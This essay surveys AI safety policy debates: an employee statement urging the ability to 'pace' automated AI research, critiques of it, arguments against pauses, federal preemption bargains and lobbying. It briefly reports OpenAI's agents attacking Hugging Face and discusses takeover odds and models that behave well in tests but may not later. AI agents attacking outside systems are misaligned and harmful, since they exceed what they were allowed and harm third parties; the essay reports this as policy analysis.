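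The signatories said that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. These tools might, for example, let one country check whether another is secretly training a large model. The Decoder points out that the statement calls only for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause.

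In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reproduces researcher Andrew Trask's count of the signatures. Trask took the number of employees from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Most employees did not sign the statement, though many of them do unrelated work and some may never have seen it. Support was stronger among senior leaders. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

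Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement, so their employees took little risk by signing it. Their signatures are still good evidence that concern about the race is common among people who know the technology well.

Several signatories went further in their own comments, which Mowshowitz quotes. Leo Gao of OpenAI said the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and had to coordinate to survive. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, said an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban might soon be necessary. A Google DeepMind safety researcher who signed as Xerxes said researchers can test whether a model behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

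Alex Zhao, another OpenAI researcher, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project. He warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The statement's signatories said that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. This answers one part of the case for leaving safety to companies, which Sacks later made when he told frontier developers that they could simply agree to slow down. The signatories did not ask for licences, audits or any other duty on developers, so someone could sign the statement and still oppose most proposed AI laws.

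### Was "pace" too weak a word?

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, thought the signatories had understated the danger. According to Mowshowitz, Soares was glad the statement existed but called it "softpedaling". The statement's first sentence says that AI could create a much better future but "that outcome is not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers who say the same about a bridge that some of them expect to collapse.

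He also called "pace" a weasel word and objected to the suggestion that better security and oversight would be enough. He would have said that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control.

Mowshowitz preferred Soares's wording but thought many of the signatories would not have signed a statement that used it. He thinks "pace" is a good word because it distinguishes preparing to slow down from slowing down now. He also thinks the statement was deliberately vague about "emerging risks" so that people who disagree about how likely AI is to kill everyone could all sign it.

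The Future of Life Institute had already made a stronger demand in 2025, when it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for building it. More than 50,000 people signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. But anyone could sign, so the total doesn't show how many people at AI companies would have supported a ban.

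A politician could still use the milder wording to claim that the companies are asking for research rather than rules. Soares's wording would make that claim harder to make, but a White House that had rejected guardrails might have ignored it.

### Researchers who distrust regulators

Some people who work on AI safety share part of the opposition to regulation. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose, who then led interpretability research at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, argued that a government moratorium would increase the risk of catastrophe. She gave three reasons:

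- Safety researchers would have to test their ideas on models no more capable than GPT-4, and might learn little about the systems that follow.
- Chips and training methods would keep improving during the pause. When it ended, developers could suddenly train much more powerful models, and society would have less time to adapt than if progress had been steady.
- Research would move underground or to countries with weaker safety rules.

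Belrose was also optimistic about alignment. She argued that an AI system is much easier to shape than a person, because researchers can inspect every number in a neural network and adjust them all during training, while nobody can directly read or rewrite a person's brain. She and Quintin Pope developed the argument two months later in *AI Is Easy to Control*, where they put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1 per cent. She wanted safety research to continue alongside the development of better models, rather than a pause.

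Her first reason has held up well, and even Amodei now makes the same point about 2023. Her optimism about alignment looks less justified after the summer of 2026. OpenAI had access to every number in its models and still didn't prevent its agents from attacking Hugging Face, because researchers can't yet reliably tell from those numbers what a model will do.

Belrose opposed a moratorium, which is much more drastic than an audit or a duty to report accidents. Her essay is therefore not an argument against regulation in general.

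Other researchers worry about governments running AI projects themselves. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research nonprofit Forethought leaned against merging the leading Western developers into one project, mainly because whoever controlled it could gain dangerous power. Sacks has a similar fear. In June 2026 he opposed giving the government shares in AI companies and warned against nationalisation, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). But an unregulated company could also acquire the concentrated power that worried Davidson and Hadshar.

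Some sceptics of regulation have since moved towards coordination. Dean Ball, a policy writer rather than a safety researcher, criticised California's SB 1047 and helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025. He now works for OpenAI and signed "Pacing the Frontier". He said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that failing to plan for one "would be negligent".

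Another OpenAI employee, who posts as @viemccoy, signed but promised to resist a permanent pause and a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". Mowshowitz says his view also changed after the attack on Hugging Face. He had thought it premature to force developers to slow down and considered the available tools poor, but after the attack he thought OpenAI might have to stop and fix its models immediately.

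These individual cases show that some people who dislike regulation consider preparing for a slowdown a separate question, but not how many sceptics have changed their minds.

### Trading state laws for federal ones

Some safety advocates would accept federal preemption in return for strong federal rules. Bullock, who calls himself "an AI safety guy", supports what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress would replace state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports with federal rules on the same subjects. He considers this a very reasonable compromise.

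Bullock thinks a federal agency could do what the states can't. Illinois requires frontier developers to hire auditors but doesn't clearly empower an agency to write detailed rules for them. He expects auditors to compete for clients by demanding as little as possible from them. A federal agency could license auditors, ban conflicts of interest and set minimum standards for each audit. It could also set standards for safety plans. That would prevent developers from doing what he says xAI did in California, where it complied with SB 53 by publishing a plan that described its practices only in general terms.

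His longer-term reason is that the federal government will probably have to regulate AI closely if it becomes a serious threat to national security, and officials can't acquire the necessary expertise in a few weeks. He therefore wants Congress to start building that expertise now, even though Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has seemed sceptical of AI safety.

But Bullock opposed the June draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, and no court had yet interpreted that phrase in a preemption law. He thought courts would probably apply the phrase to more than the three state laws on frontier safety. He also criticised the draft for leaving unclear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's safeguards inadequate.

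After the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act narrowed its preemption of state laws and strengthened its audit rules, Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", according to *What They're Saying*, a press release from the office of Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, called the bill "a step in the right direction". The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, liked the bill but did not want it to override state laws before the federal replacements were ready. All three reactions come from the press release, and Trahan had no reason to include people who disliked the bill.

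The bargain also had many opponents. On 18 June more than 130 organisations, including unions and consumer groups, asked Congress to reject the earlier draft, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). Roll Call reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In September, 20 organisations sent the Senate a letter asking the government to set binding safety standards and require independent evaluations (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They also told Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The organisations included Encode AI, the Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Malo Bourgon of MIRI, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, and AI researcher Alexander Turner signed as individuals.

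Bullock and these signatories disagree less than they seem to. He is willing to give up state laws for federal ones that are at least as good, and they object to giving them up for weaker ones. They disagree mainly about when to give up state laws and whether to trust what replaces them, because a state law already exists, while an agency that doesn't take safety seriously could make a federal replacement almost worthless.

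Trahan moved closer to the signatories' position in November, when she proposed floor preemption, which would set a federal minimum and let states keep stricter laws. Their letter may have helped, but the Democrats' victory in the midterms probably mattered more. Someone would still have to decide which state laws count as stricter, a question raised in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

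### Arguing from national security

Safety advocates have also changed how they describe their goals. Three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name a few months later. Researchers who want to influence these governments have a reason to use the same language.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, which sold training data to AI developers. Hendrycks was an adviser to Scale AI and xAI. They proposed that countries deter one another from recklessly trying to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any such attempt. They also wanted to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and make America more competitive, but they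 opposed a government crash programme to build superintelligence because China might feel forced to respond.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A country can usually tell that a nuclear missile has hit it, but it may not know how close a rival is to superintelligence. If it guesses wrong, it might attack a project that posed no threat.

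In his statement on the Paris summit, Amodei called for more urgency about AI's risks, but the first topic he wanted the next summit to discuss was "the need for democracies to keep the lead", Davies reports.

This language can persuade politicians who would ignore a warning about human extinction. It can also backfire, because a politician who believes the race with China matters most may conclude, as Vance did, that America should build faster and worry less. Marcus avoids this problem by arguing for cooperation, though this probably reduces his influence in Washington.

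### Distrust of the companies

Some people in the AI safety community distrust AI companies more than they distrust politicians. An argument that circulated there around 2024 holds that companies' policy teams are ordinary lobbyists, however sincere their members may be. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A frontier developer needs enormous sums for computing power.
2. Investors and cloud providers won't supply them to a company that might hold back a profitable model for altruistic reasons.
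3. Even a developer that cares about safety must therefore maximise profit, or a rival that does so will replace it.
4. Such a company won't pay its policy staff to propose rules that would seriously reduce its profits.

Commercial incentives can bias AI companies' policy research without anyone lying. Managers can reject inconvenient proposals, and employees can avoid writing them because they want to keep their jobs and shares. People who accept this argument tend to want talented policy researchers to work for governments and nonprofits instead. They make an exception for technical safety research because companies also want their products to be safe, which is close to Zuckerberg's view.

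Those who made this argument also predicted that companies would abandon their voluntary safety policies when these became inconvenient. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause fits this prediction well, and the companies' requests to the government fit it too. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, OpenAI asked the government to preempt state laws with a "purely voluntary" national framework. TechNet, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, suggested a moratorium on state laws about frontier models until there were national standards.

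But a trade group doesn't always speak for each member, and Amodei publicly opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium in June 2025. He has since asked for a law that would let the government block the release of Anthropic's own models. Investors still bought tens of billions of dollars of shares from Anthropic, so the second step of the argument is too strong, because they evidently tolerate some caution from a company that is growing quickly.

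Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* argues that the industry benefits when people who want regulation quarrel with each other. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Deborah Raji, who study present harms such as biased algorithms, had accused AI safety groups of diverting attention from those harms to speculative ones. The article, whose author belongs to the safety community, replies that both sides want mandatory evaluations and that technology companies far outspend them. It counts 30 Meta lobbyists working on AI and cites research showing that two-thirds of European Parliament members' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry and trade associations.

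These figures show that companies had far more access to politicians, but they don't show that the quarrel caused any bill to fail. Transformer's best evidence that companies encourage the quarrel is a remark by Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, that people should focus on current problems instead of "speculative future risks". Clegg may have said this because he believed it, rather than to encourage the quarrel.

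The two sides have cooperated more since then. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, and Consumer Reports signed the September 2026 letter to the Senate alongside organisations that worry about human extinction.

### Open Asteroid Impact

On 1 April 2024 a writer known as Linch launched a website for Open Asteroid Impact, a fictional start-up that would steer asteroids into the Earth to mine them. The company claimed to care deeply about safety, and said it had to move as fast as possible because less responsible competitors would otherwise hit the Earth first.

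At the time, Linch worked almost full-time for a foundation, giving grants for AI safety and the prevention of biological disasters. In a later explanation of the jokes, he says he was mainly mocking OpenAI, but also its competitors and much of the discussion of AI safety and policy. The invented company had a "Responsible Slinging Policy", a parody of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The company said it kept its software secret for safety, but rented out its machines to anyone who could pay.

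In one joke about regulatory capture, the company works with regulators to ban dangerous research while obtaining exemptions for its own large projects. Linch says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publicly asked for regulation but worked hard to stop any that might hurt them. Sacks made a similar accusation against Anthropic the following year, but he wanted less regulation as a result, while Linch was mocking companies for avoiding it.

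Linch also jokes about the race with other countries, mocking people who go straight from supporting America to supporting American "death robots" without explaining the steps in between. He accepts that it may matter which country builds advanced AI first, and that some countries may be safer than others.

Matthew Barnett, an optimist about AI, wrote the site's section on independent safety evaluators. After April Fools' Day, he published a critique arguing that the comparison with asteroids fails because AI might cure people's diseases, while an asteroid strike has no plausible benefit for the people it hits. Slowing AI down therefore has a downside that the joke leaves out.
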